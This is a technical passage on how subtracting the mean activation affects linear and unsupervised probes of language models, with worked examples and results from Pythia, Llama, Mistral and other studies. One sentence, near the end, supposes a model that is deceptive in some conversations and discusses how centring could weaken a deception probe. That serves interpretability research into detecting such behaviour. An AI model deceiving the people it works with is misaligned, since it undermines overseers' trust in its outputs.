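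A direct test would be to train models that differ only in whether they normalise, and compare the mean's share at each layer. The Outlier Protected block changes too many things at once to serve as that test. Several smaller observations also lack an explanation. Kurtosis still rises slowly in models with the Outlier Protected block, to about 20 at 1.2 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations form a second time in the last two layers, and Shi and colleagues have not identified the mechanism. GPT-2's final block increases the length of the mean from 166 to 379.

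## When can subtracting the mean change a linear probe?

A cloud of activations can lie far from the origin without harming a probe, because the intercept can move the boundary to wherever the cloud is. Dataset centring moves the cloud instead. For any weights w, intercept b and mean activation μ,

w·(h − μ) + b = w·h + (b − w·μ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe on the raw activation h, with the same weights and a different intercept. In the toy model from earlier, the two activations (6, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 2) have mean (6, 2, 1.5), and the probe had w = (1, 1, −1) and b = −6.5. Centring turns the activations into (0, 1, −0.5) and (0, −1, 0.5). With the same weights and an intercept of 0, the scores are still 1.5 and −1.5.

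### Why a well-fitted intercept makes centring redundant

The identity shows that raw and centred probes can express the same rules. We also need to show that fitting picks the same rule from both. Suppose we choose w and b to minimise

sum of loss(w·hᵢ + b, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the penalty leaves b alone. The proof takes three steps.

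1. Pair each raw probe (w, b) with the centred probe (w, b + w·μ). Every centred probe has exactly one raw partner.
2. Partners give every example the same score, so their total loss is the same.
3. Partners have the same w, so they pay the same penalty.

The best raw probe and the best centred probe therefore make identical predictions. This holds for any loss that depends only on the score, including logistic loss and squared error.

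For ridge regression we can also see it by calculus. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = ȳ − w·μ, where ȳ is the average label. Substituting this back leaves

sum of (w·(hᵢ − μ) − (yᵢ − ȳ))² + λ‖w‖²

The activations now appear only as differences from μ. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives the same formula for b and concludes that fitting an intercept is equivalent to centring both the activations and the targets.

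Logistic regression has no such formula for b, but the pairing argument still applies. However, a best probe may not exist. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, scaling up its w and b keeps lowering the loss towards zero. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RAPTOR* that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable. A penalty on w restores a finite solution as long as the training data contain both classes.

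The identity also assumes one fixed μ. Centring the test set on its own mean shifts it by a different vector from the training set, which can change the predictions of even a perfectly fitted probe.

### Probes without a free intercept

Without an intercept, the boundary is fixed to the origin, so the position of the cloud matters.

A large, steady mean can make up for the missing intercept. Adding βμ/‖μ‖² to the weights changes the score of an activation h by β(μ·h)/‖μ‖², which equals β when h has the same component along μ as the mean does. If nearly all activations do, the added weight shifts scores by about β, just as an intercept would. In the toy model, the first coordinate can act as an intercept because it is 6 for both activations. The weights (−1/12, 1, −1) with no intercept give scores of 1.5 and −1.5, with the first coordinate contributing −0.5 to each. Wang and colleagues call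 this kind of weight a surrogate bias and observed it in probes of Pythia.

The surrogate incurs a smaller ridge penalty when the mean μ is longer. A shift of 6.5 needs extra weight of length 0.65 if μ has length 10, but only 0.065 if μ has length 100, which reduces the penalty a hundredfold. The surrogate works less well when the activations vary along μ. If their projections onto μ vary by 10%, a shift of 6.5 adds noise of about 0.65 to the scores.

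Centring removes the surrogate and forces the boundary through μ. This is often close to the right place when the classes are balanced, because μ then lies midway between the two class means, but it can be a bad place when they are unbalanced. Suppose a dataset has nine true statements for every false one, and that along the useful direction the true ones average 1 and the false ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A boundary at the raw origin misclassifies about 2% of each class. The overall mean is 0.8, so centring moves the boundary there, and it misclassifies about a third of the true statements.

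A penalised intercept is an intermediate case. The pairing argument fails at its third step because paired probes have different intercepts and so incur different penalties. Users can penalise the intercept by accident, since weight decay in common deep-learning libraries shrinks it along with the weights unless the user exempts it. Emneby et al. and Gao et al. both do not penalise the intercept.

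### Stopping before the optimum

The identity applies to probes trained to the optimum. If the activations are not centred at zero, gradient descent can converge so slowly that training ends before the probe reaches that optimum.

Take a single coordinate h with mean 10 and variance 1, and fit a slope w and an intercept b by minimising half the average squared error. The curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction, contains the average of h² (the variance plus the squared mean), the average of h, and 1:

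[[101, 10], [10, 1]]

Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the steepest and flattest directions. They add up to 102 and multiply to 1, so they are about 101.99 and 0.0098. The condition number is their ratio, about 10,400.

The steepest direction limits the step size, because longer steps risk overshooting. With a step size of 1/101.99, each step removes about one part in 10,400 of the error along the flattest direction, so this error takes about 24,000 steps to shrink tenfold. The offset also slows learning along other coordinates. At the same step size, the error along a separate coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 takes about 234 steps to shrink tenfold. After centring, every curvature is 1, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the optimum in one step.

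| Mean of the coordinate (variance 1) | Condition number | Steps to shrink the slowest error tenfold | Steps for a separate zero-mean coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 119 | 273 | 24 |
| 10 | 10,400 | 24,000 | 234 |
| 30 | 814,000 | 1.9 million | 2,076 |

For large means, the condition number grows with roughly the fourth power of the mean. Real activations can have means this large. With the offset that Adler and colleagues measured in GPT-2's last layer, the error in a typical direction would take about 19,000 steps to shrink tenfold if the spread were even across all dimensions.

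The slow direction in the example tilts the fitted line around the middle of the data, raising the slope and lowering the intercept by about ten times as much. The fast direction moves the average prediction, almost entirely through the slope. Suppose the correct answer is 1 for every example, so the ideal probe has slope 0 and intercept 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent soon reaches a slope of about 0.098 and an intercept of about 0.01. The average prediction is then 0.99, but the probe predicts 0.89 at h = 9 and 1.09 at h = 11, although the correct answer is 1 at both. The slope is acting as a surrogate bias even though the probe has an intercept, and this effect takes tens of thousands of steps to fade.

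Wang and colleagues derive the same effect for a whole activation vector. Let rᵢ be the prediction minus the target for example i, and r̄ its average. Then

gradient for w = average of rᵢ(hᵢ − μ) + r̄μ
gradient for b = r̄

While the mean error r̄ is nonzero, each gradient step pushes the weights w along the mean activation μ, ‖μ‖ times as strongly as it pushes the bias b. Centring the activations removes this r̄μ term. Centring the targets nearly removes it for a regression probe that starts from zero, because r̄ is then close to zero from the beginning.

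### How the choice of solver matters

Adam does not prevent a surrogate bias. It scales each parameter's step separately, so early in training every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. After T steps the intercept has moved by about ηT at most, which is 1 for a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps. The weights can shift the average score much faster because they all move at once. If μ has length 50 spread evenly over 768 coordinates, one step at this learning rate changes the average score by about 1.4 through the weights and by 0.001 through the intercept.

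Rescaling each parameter also cannot remove the link between slope and intercept. In the example with mean 10, the best such rescaling lowers the condition number from about 10,400 to about 400, while centring lowers it to 1.

L-BFGS estimates the curvature from recent gradients to choose better steps, and it usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. It can still stop early if it reaches an iteration limit or has a loose stopping rule. A small gradient is weak evidence of convergence along a flat direction, because the remaining error equals the gradient divided by the curvature. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) stopped optimising only when every coordinate of the gradient was at most 0.000001 in magnitude. Even with a curvature of 0.0098, that leaves an error of only about 0.0001.

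Closed-form solvers for ridge regression take no training steps. If the intercept is fitted without a penalty, they give the same predictions with and without centring, apart from rounding errors.

Even after full convergence, centring can change the probe if many probes fit the training data equally well. An unpenalised regression on 500 statements and 4,096 coordinates has infinitely many perfect fits. Gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², so it implicitly penalises the intercept. Raw and centred activations then generally lead to different probes, which can disagree on new examples.

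An experiment on a related problem shows that training can miss a better solution that the model is able to express. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, predicted what data a network had been trained on from linear readings of its weights. Subtracting a fixed reference from the weights is equivalent to adding a constant to those readings, so a model with a trainable constant can express centring. For a set of ResNet image models, accuracy was 91.09% on raw weights and 95.36% after subtracting the mean. A trainable constant reached only 91.11% when it started at zero, but 96.70% when it started at the value equivalent to centring. Their system passes the readings through a further trained network, so its loss is not convex and the size of the effect does not carry over to linear probes.

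### Thresholds, cosines and principal components

Centring does not change the difference of class means, because μ cancels in the subtraction, so it affects only the threshold the probe needs. In the toy model, this direction gave the two classes scores of 5 and 0, and a threshold of zero does not separate them properly because one class scores exactly zero. Centring changes the scores to 2.5 and −2.5, which makes zero the right threshold.

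*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) analyses probes of this kind on classes placed symmetrically around zero, so they need no intercept. Centring produces that symmetry only if the classes are balanced. If 90% of the examples are positive and the classes' mean scores are 5 apart, centring moves those means to 0.5 and −4.5, which leaves a threshold of zero far too close to the positive class. A threshold halfway between the two class means avoids this problem with or without centring. Gao and colleagues use such a threshold for their difference-of-means baseline.

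Cosine similarity depends on the position of the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. An intercept fitted afterwards cannot undo this change. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses ridge regression to relate cosine similarities between a language model's activations to the semantic similarities implied by its behaviour. Centring the activations beforehand raised the baseline fit's average R² (the share of variance explained) from 0.493 to 0.569.

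The same issue arises when activations are scaled to unit length, because the order of scaling and centring matters. If the mean μ is large, all the activations have similar lengths, so dividing each by its length before centring mostly preserves the differences in their distance from μ. If we centre first, scaling puts every activation at distance 1 from the mean, so a mild and an extreme example in the same direction become identical.

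Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data extend furthest, and researchers often keep only the first few directions before fitting a probe. If the data are uncentred, extent is measured from the origin, and *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that the first component then tends to line up with the mean. For example, if the mean has length 10 and the variance is 1 in every direction, the average squared distance from the origin is 101 along the first component and 1 along each of the others.

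If the match is exact, the second uncentred component is the first centred one, the third is the second, and so on, as *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) points out. Leaving the data uncentred then wastes one component. This is serious for a probe that keeps one or two components but trivial in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, which keeps 200 when it measures accuracy.

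### Low numerical precision

Floating-point formats store large numbers more coarsely than small ones. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 100 are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate averages 100 and the property shifts it by 0.1, rounding can erase the shift. The mean has to be subtracted before rounding, because centring afterwards cannot recover the lost signal.

Cao and colleagues apply this principle to training in a 4-bit format. They split the activations into their mean and the remainder, then round the two parts separately. Late in training, subtracting the mean substantially reduced the number of very large activation values, so the format could represent the remainder more finely.

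Arithmetic on raw activations can also lose information that was preserved when they were stored. One way to compute a variance is to subtract the squared mean from the average square. For a coordinate with mean 1,000 and variance 0.01, that means subtracting 1,000,000 from 1,000,000.01. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.01 is rounded to 1,000,000 and the variance is lost. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted their probes in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes this rounding error negligible.

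### Unequal scales and the ridge penalty

Centring does not change the spread of the activations. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 still has that standard deviation after we subtract its mean. To contribute as much to the score as a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, it needs ten times the weight. A ridge penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so the penalty for using this coordinate is a hundred times as large.

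Emneby and colleagues give the exact effect for each principal component of the centred data. With n examples, the weight on a component is

weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

The penalty therefore shrinks each component's weight to a fraction variance/(variance + λ/n) of its unpenalised value. If λ/n is 0.1, a component with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%, so a probe could miss a clear signal even with a perfect intercept and a fully converged solver.

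Standardising removes the disadvantage by giving every coordinate a variance of 1. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardise so that the penalty applies equally to all coordinates. Gao and colleagues do it so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of λ. The resulting probe is still linear in the raw activations. Gao and colleagues convert it back by dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, then subtracting the dot product of the new weights and μ from the intercept.

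Standardising gives each coordinate the same variance, but a direction that combines several coordinates can still have low variance. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, the variance along the direction of their difference is only 0.01, so the penalty still suppresses a signal there. Whitening would equalise the variance across all directions.

Low-variance directions can also contain mostly noise. In a finite sample, a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, and an unpenalised probe divides that covariance by the direction's variance. Emneby and colleagues show that the resulting weight is typically the target's standard deviation divided by the product of the direction's standard deviation and √n, where n is the number of examples. With 8,000 examples and a target standard deviation of 1, the weight is about 0.01 for a direction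 with standard deviation 1 and about 1.1 for one with standard deviation 0.01.

They saw the consequences when they predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. The unpenalised probe's squared error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new names, while a ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The penalty helps here for the same reason it hurts when the signal is small. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, found a similar trade-off for binary features. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the ridge penalty's bias against features that are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, but makes the estimated weights more variable.

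### What the LeJEPA lemmas prove

Two lemmas in *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) can be misread as proof that off-centre or anisotropic activations harm linear probes. The paper proposes a way to train image models whose output vectors, or embeddings, spread equally in every direction, and uses the lemmas to justify this. Both lemmas compare an evenly spread set of embeddings with an uneven set that contains the same features and has the same total variance, and both use a regression without an intercept.

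The first lemma shows that, with a ridge penalty, every uneven set gives the probe a larger bias than the even set for some target. A larger bias means that the probe's average estimate is further from the true weights. In the proof, the true weights lie along the direction with the smallest variance, where the penalty shrinks them most. Suppose λ/n is 0.1 and the variances are 1.9 and 0.1 in the uneven set and 1 and 1 in the even set. The penalty removes 50% of a weight on the low-variance direction in the uneven set, compared with 9% in the even set. But it removes only 5% of a weight on the high-variance direction, so the uneven set gives a smaller bias for a target that depends only on that direction.

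Critics have focused on this worst-case assumption. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) argues that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from uneven embeddings. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives a more precise version, showing that when target strength and total variance are fixed, equal variances uniquely minimise the worst possible ridge bias. This singles out one covariance among Gaussians but does not rule out other distributions with the same covariance.

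The second lemma assumes no penalty and equal, independent noise in the labels. Under these assumptions, the total variance of the estimated weights is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over all directions, which is smallest when the variances are equal. In the example, the sum is 10.5 for the uneven set and 2 for the even one. Uneven variances therefore make the probe's direction less stable, but they don't necessarily make its predictions worse. The uncertain weights multiply coordinates that barely vary, and the two effects cancel exactly on average over the training activations.

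Both lemmas concern the spread around the mean, so neither shows that an offset is harmful. In a regression without an intercept, adding a mean to the same cloud of points cannot reduce the average squared value along any direction, so it cannot increase the total in the second lemma.

### Why the best weights differ from the difference of class means

A probe's weights can point well away from the difference between the class means even when the fit is perfect. That difference shows how the activations change with the property, but the best weights also depend on the noise.

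For example, suppose the first of two coordinates averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while the second averages 0 for both. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference of means points along the first coordinate, and a probe in that direction classifies 84% of statements correctly. The second coordinate can't separate true statements from false ones by itself, but it contains most of the noise that affects the first. Weights of (1, −0.9) subtract that noise and raise the accuracy to 99%.

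*The Geometry of Truth* proves that, for two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. The difference of means gives θ, so the two directions agree if the classes spread equally in every direction. Subtracting the mean changes neither direction, because Σ and the difference between the class means stay the same.

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the gap in 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly when an activation from its step-by-step reasoning was inserted into a prompt that asks for a direct answer. They multiplied each probe's weights by the covariance of the activations, which reverses the effect of Σ⁻¹. The multiplied weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference of class means. The original weights had a similarity of 0.30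 with the multiplied weights in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

Gao and colleagues compared a tuned logistic probe with the difference of means across six models and six datasets. The logistic probe was more accurate by 7 percentage points on average, or by 4 points at the best layer. When they dropped a fifth of the training data, the difference-of-means direction changed less than the logistic probe's direction, averaged over layers.

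With no penalty, ridge regression on yes-or-no labels gives the probe direction as the inverse covariance matrix times the difference of class means. As the penalty λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of class means.

In the birth-year experiment, which had a numerical target, the penalty also affected whether the probe direction influenced the model's output. Emneby and colleagues replaced the part of one person's activation along the probe direction with the corresponding part of another's. With the unpenalised direction, the model's predicted decade of birth was no closer to the second person's than with no replacement. A ridge direction chosen for its effect on the model roughly halved the squared error, although that probe had predicted birth years less accurately on its training data.

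## Does centring help when it is tested?

In the most direct test, centring the activations either barely changed a linear probe's score or ruined it, depending on how the researchers had prepared the probe's target values. Centring has a larger effect on measurements based on cosine similarity, and sometimes makes them worse. When a probe learns without labels, centring can determine which property it finds.

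### A two-by-two test

Wang and colleagues ran this test while studying when Pythia models acquire different kinds of information during pretraining. Five of their probes predict token statistics taken from a large collection of Wikipedia text. Three of these statistics are log-probabilities. The unigram version uses a token's overall frequency, the bigram version uses its probability given the previous token, and the trigram version uses its probability given the previous two. The other two are pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, each measuring the change in log-probability from taking one more previous token into account.

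Each target is a number, so each probe is a linear regression with weights and an intercept. Wang and colleagues trained the probes with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, making ten passes through the data in batches of 256 tokens. They tested the probes on tokens and token sequences absent from the training set. The experiments covered five layers and five stages of Pythia-410M's pretraining, using raw or centred activations and raw or centred targets. Centring a target means subtracting its average over the training set.

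The table gives the median R² over the 25 combinations of layer and stage. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse than that.

| Target | Average of target | Distance the intercept can move | Nothing centred | Only activations centred | Only targets centred | Both centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
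| Unigram log-probability | −6.93 | 1.46 | 0.66 | −2.75 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Bigram log-probability | −3.54 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −1.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Bigram PMI | 2.91 | 0.66 | 0.27 | −2.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Trigram log-probability | −2.29 | 4.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Trigram PMI | 0.99 | 4.25 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

For the unigram and bigram targets, centring only the activations made R² negative in all 25 combinations. When the targets were also centred, centring the activations changed the median R² by at most 0.02.

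### Why the intercept fell short

The unigram training data fill 146 batches, so ten passes take 1,460 steps. Adam can move the intercept by roughly one learning rate per step, or about 1.46 in total. The target averages −6.93, so an intercept starting near zero would need almost 7,000 steps, or 47 passes, to reach it. The smaller bigram datasets allow only 660 steps, while the larger trigram datasets allow 4,250, enough for the intercept to reach either trigram average. The probes failed only where the intercept could not move far enough in the available steps, which is strong evidence for this explanation.

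With raw activations, the weights compensate for the slow intercept. While the average error r̄ is large, the r̄μ term in the weights' gradient builds up a surrogate bias. This bias grows much faster than the intercept because all 1,024 weights change at once. It let the unigram probe reach an R² of 0.66 with nothing centred.

After centring, only the intercept can change the average prediction over the training set, because w·(h − μ) averages to zero there for any weights. If the intercept reaches only −1.46, the predictions are still too high by about 5.5 on average. A constant error d lowers R² by d² divided by the variance of the targets, so a probe can predict the differences between tokens very well and still have a negative R².

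Centring the targets solves the problem because it removes the large constant that the weights or the intercept would otherwise have to fit. However, the unigram probe scored higher with nothing centred (0.66) than with centred targets (0.53 or 0.51). This gap is unexplained, and it does not appear for the other targets.

A separate comparison shows that the failed probes had got little wrong. It covers all layers and the later stages of pretraining, with centred activations throughout. Leaving the unigram targets raw lowered the median R² from 0.83 to −2.99, but the correlation between predictions and targets fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. In the larger Pythia-1B, R² fell from 0.86 to −2.87 and the correlation from 0.94 to 0.93. For the bigram targets, the correlation did not change.

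Correlation ignores constant errors, so these probes had learned how tokens differ and got only the overall level wrong. Subtracting the average training error from their predictions would have fixed most of the problem. The failure is clearly in the probe, but a researcher who saw only the R² of −2.99 might conclude that Pythia has no usable information about word frequency.

Wang and colleagues point out that classification has no target average to fit, but a rare class can still create a milder version of the problem. If 1% of examples are positive and the activations are centred, the intercept should initially move towards about log(0.01/0.99) = −4.6. After 1,000 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.001, it would be near −1, a probability of 27%. The probe might still rank the examples correctly, but its probabilities would be far too high.

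### A sound score with a distorted direction

Researchers often want a probe's direction as well as its score. Wang and colleagues used the direction to measure how strongly the model's next-token loss depends on a concept, and they call this measure Optimization Engagement. They took the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations and calculated what share of the gradients' squared length lay along the probe's direction. They then divided this share by the average for random directions and took the base-2 logarithm. A result of 0 means the direction matters no more than a random one, and 1 means it matters twice as much.

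As a baseline, they also trained probes on randomly assigned targets, which gave the probes nothing real to learn. These targets had roughly the same average as the real ones, so the pressure to build a surrogate bias was the same. The table shows the median engagement of the random-target probes.

| Target | Nothing centred | Only activations centred | Only targets centred | Both centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
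| Unigram log-probability | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Bigram PMI | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

When nothing was centred, the share of the loss gradient along these meaningless directions was up to 1.6 times the random average. The weights pointed mostly along a direction set by the mean activation, and the loss is sensitive to that direction. Centring the targets removed most of the effect.

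The inflated baseline affected the study's main measure, Concept Energy, which is the engagement of the real probe minus that of the random-target probe. For bigram log-probability, the median Concept Energy was 0.16 with nothing centred and 0.41 with both centred. R² was nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.63 and 0.65, so it did not reveal the problem. The real probes' directions had probably shifted too. Adding the median baseline engagement to the median Concept Energy gives the real probes an engagement of about 0.81 with nothing centred and 0.54 with both centred, although medians do not add exactly.

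Centring only the activations reduced the random-target probes' engagement but left it well above zero. This may be because Adam works on batches of 256 tokens, whose means are never exactly zero even when the dataset's mean is. A large and lasting average error would therefore still push the weights along high-variance directions of the activations. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

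The study compared raw and centred activations on all twelve of its tasks, seven of which were classification tasks such as identifying a word's part of speech. All the number-valued targets were centred. Across all 24 layers, and from step 64 of pretraining onwards, the rank correlation between Concept Energy computed from raw activations and from centred ones was between 0.81 and 0.99, depending on the task. Centring did not change the order of events that the study set out to measure. The largest difference was in predicting a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence, where the median Concept Energy from step 64 onwards was 0.08 with centred activations and 0.02 with raw ones.

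### Comparisons based on cosine similarity

Centring changes cosine similarities, which is why it improved the ridge regression in *From Associations to Activations*. That study covered eight instruction-tuned models, most from families that use RMSNorm. With all the predictors included, among them the words each model chose as related from a list, centring raised the average R² from 0.503 to 0.587. The gain was much smaller when the comparison used only the best layer for each model and prompt, with R² rising from 0.665 to 0.691.

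Centring also made the model's behaviour appear more informative. Its word choices added 0.022 to R² with centred activations and only 0.004 with raw ones. However, this regression is not a linear probe, because its inputs are five similarity scores rather than activations, and centring changes the quantity it predicts. The higher R² shows that centred similarities are easier to predict from the other measures, not that a probe would find more information in centred activations.

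Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a case where centring improved the overall result but worsened its parts. Robbani tested whether Mistral-7B arranges demographic groups as their real survey answers do. A prompt described each group, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49, and the activation at the last token represented it. The 169 groups belonged to six types, such as age with party or education with income. The norm of the mean activation was 95% of the average activation norm, so the cosine distances between groups were small, with a median of 0.10. The table shows the correlation at layer 17 between these distances and the differences in survey answers.

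| Groups compared | Raw activations | Centred activations |
|---|---|---|
| All six types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centring raised the overall correlation by 0.07 to 0.16 at every layer, but lowered the correlation within all three types that Robbani checked. The overall gain came from putting the distances for different types on a similar scale, not from sharper distinctions between similar groups, so Robbani kept the raw activations. A mean over 169 mixed groups need not be the centre of any one type, so groups of the same type can still share a large vector after centring.

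The benefit also varies between model families. One test measured how strongly 14 open models represent a word they were prompted to think about. Raw cosine similarities were very noisy for Gemma 3 but not for Qwen3 or Tulu 3, because Gemma 3 has a few coordinates with extremely large values that dominate the similarity. Centring helped, so these values must be fairly constant across tokens, unlike massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens. The mean came from 50 prompts that did not mention the word, so subtracting it could not remove the signal.

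### Standardised probes on RMSNorm models

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, used a true linear probe. They trained a logistic regression on activations from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, to predict which of four options correctly answered a question about an image. They first standardised each coordinate, a step they call essential. Without it, they say, the size of the activations dominates the steps of the L-BFGS solver, and accuracy reflects scale more than information. They don't report accuracy without standardisation alongside this explanation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

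Zhang and colleagues' setup makes scale a plausible problem. Each probe had 2,048 input coordinates and trained on four-fifths of the 191 questions. With far fewer examples than coordinates, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which set the probe learns. The same penalty has less effect when a model's activations are larger. The study used one fixed penalty to compare five differently trained versions of the same model, so differences in scale could have biased the comparison, and centring alone would not have fixed this.

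Gao and colleagues offer an indirect comparison. On the same six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they also tested a logistic probe with a fixed penalty. Both this probe and their tuned logistic probe used standardised activations, while the difference of class means used raw ones. The fixed-penalty probe beat the difference of means by 3.6 percentage points averaged over layers, but by only 0.9 points at the best layer. Tuning the penalty added another 3.5 points averaged over layers and 3.1 points at the best layer.

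The fixed-penalty probe and the difference of means also choose their directions differently, so we cannot attribute even the 0.9 points to standardising alone. At good layers, a raw probe with a sensible threshold was nearly as accurate as a standardised probe with an untuned penalty.

None of these studies of RMSNorm models isolates the effect of dataset centring on a probe trained with labels, and the Pythia models in the two-by-two test use LayerNorm. The proof that a fully fitted intercept makes centring redundant applies to both kinds of model. The effect on an undertrained probe could differ between them, because it depends on the size of the offset in the model and layer being probed.

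### Probes that learn without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS; Burns and colleagues, 2022) uses unlabelled data to look for a direction that represents truth. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) showed that the choice of which mean to subtract can determine which direction CCS finds.

Each example in CCS is a pair of prompts. One might contain a film review followed by the claim that its sentiment is positive, and the other the same review with the claim that its sentiment is negative. Exactly one claim is true, but the researcher does not need to know which. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "positive" claim is true and a probability p⁻ that the "negative" claim is true. For each pair, training minimises

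(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

A probe can reach zero loss without learning about truth, by giving 1 to every prompt that ends in "positive" and 0 to every prompt that ends in "negative". To prevent this, CCS standardises the "positive" and "negative" prompts separately, subtracting each group's own mean. In the example below, the first coordinate represents the final word and the second represents truth.

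| Prompt | Raw activation | Minus the overall mean | Minus the mean of its own half |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive", true | (3, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| "Positive", false | (3, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| "Negative", true | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| "Negative", false | (1, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

Subtracting the overall mean leaves the difference between the final words intact. Only subtracting a separate mean for each final word removes it. A probe trained with labels would learn to ignore the first coordinate, which does not predict the label. CCS has no labels, so centring changes which solutions are available to it, and more training cannot replace centring.

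Centring with separate means does not remove every distracting feature. Following an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2023), Laurito and colleagues added one random word, such as "banana", to half of the pairs and another, such as "shed", to the rest. Both prompts in a pair got the same word, so it should not have affected the contrast between them, but the CCS probes often learned to distinguish the random words and were close to chance on sentiment.

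Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model represents combinations of features, so the random word changes the gap between the "positive" and "negative" prompts. Suppose this gap, along some direction, is 4 for "banana" pairs and 2 for "shed" pairs. The average gap is 3, so the usual centring leaves gaps of 1 and −1. A probe can use this remainder to give opposite answers within each pair, which the loss rewards. They also show that, after centring, the loss favours directions along which the differences within pairs vary most, so a probe can find a prominent distracting feature instead of truth.

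Their remedy, Cluster-Norm, clusters the pairs by the average of their two activations, then standardises the two halves within each cluster. Every pair contains one true and one false claim, and one "positive" and one "negative" ending, so these features mostly cancel in the average, leaving shared content such as the random word. In the example, every pair in the "banana" cluster has a gap of 4, and subtracting that cluster's means reduces that gap to zero.

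The table gives average accuracy on sentiment at layer 24 of Mistral-7B. The second method skips the CCS loss and takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

| Method | Means of the two halves | Means within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component of the differences | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.94 on the same task, so the activations did contain the sentiment. Clustering also helped in five other models.

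Laurito and colleagues used clusters only for training. They standardised the test data without them, because a new pair might not belong to any training cluster. The distracting contrast was therefore still present in the test activations, so the higher accuracy means that the probes had learned a better direction.

Clustering also raised accuracy when the distraction was the stated opinion of a fictional character called Alice. On a fourth dataset, however, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure that Farquhar and colleagues reported. CCS scored well there with or without clusters, so strong distractions do not always mislead the probe. The method also cannot distinguish what a model knows from what it is simulating someone else knowing.

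### When centring deletes signal

Subtracting one fixed mean removes nothing that a probe with a well-fitted intercept could use. Subtracting a different mean μ_g from each group g gives each group its own intercept, b − w·μ_g, and so removes any information in the differences between the groups' averages. This helps when those differences come from something irrelevant to the property being probed, and hurts when they come from that property.

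CCS runs this risk when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that 90% of the reviews are positive. The truth coordinate in the earlier example then averages 0.4 over the "positive" prompts and −0.4 over the "negative" ones. For a positive review, centring moves the true claim from 0.5 to 0.1 and the false claim from −0.5 to −0.1, which shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.2. If every review were positive, the truth coordinate would be constant within each set of prompts, and centring would remove it entirely.

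The same can happen to a probe trained with labels. If a model is deceptive throughout some conversations and honest throughout others, centring each conversation on its own mean would remove the average difference between them, which may be most of the signal a deception probe uses. Centring by topic is safer if every topic has the same proportion of true and false statements, because the topic means then differ only in ways unrelated to truth.

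### Using a mean from another dataset

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and applies it to another whose mean activation differs by Δμ. Whether to subtract the original mean or the new one depends on why the mean changed. With the original mean, the average score on the new data differs from the training average by w·Δμ. Switching to the new mean lowers every score by w·Δμ, which is equivalent to raising the probe's threshold by that amount.

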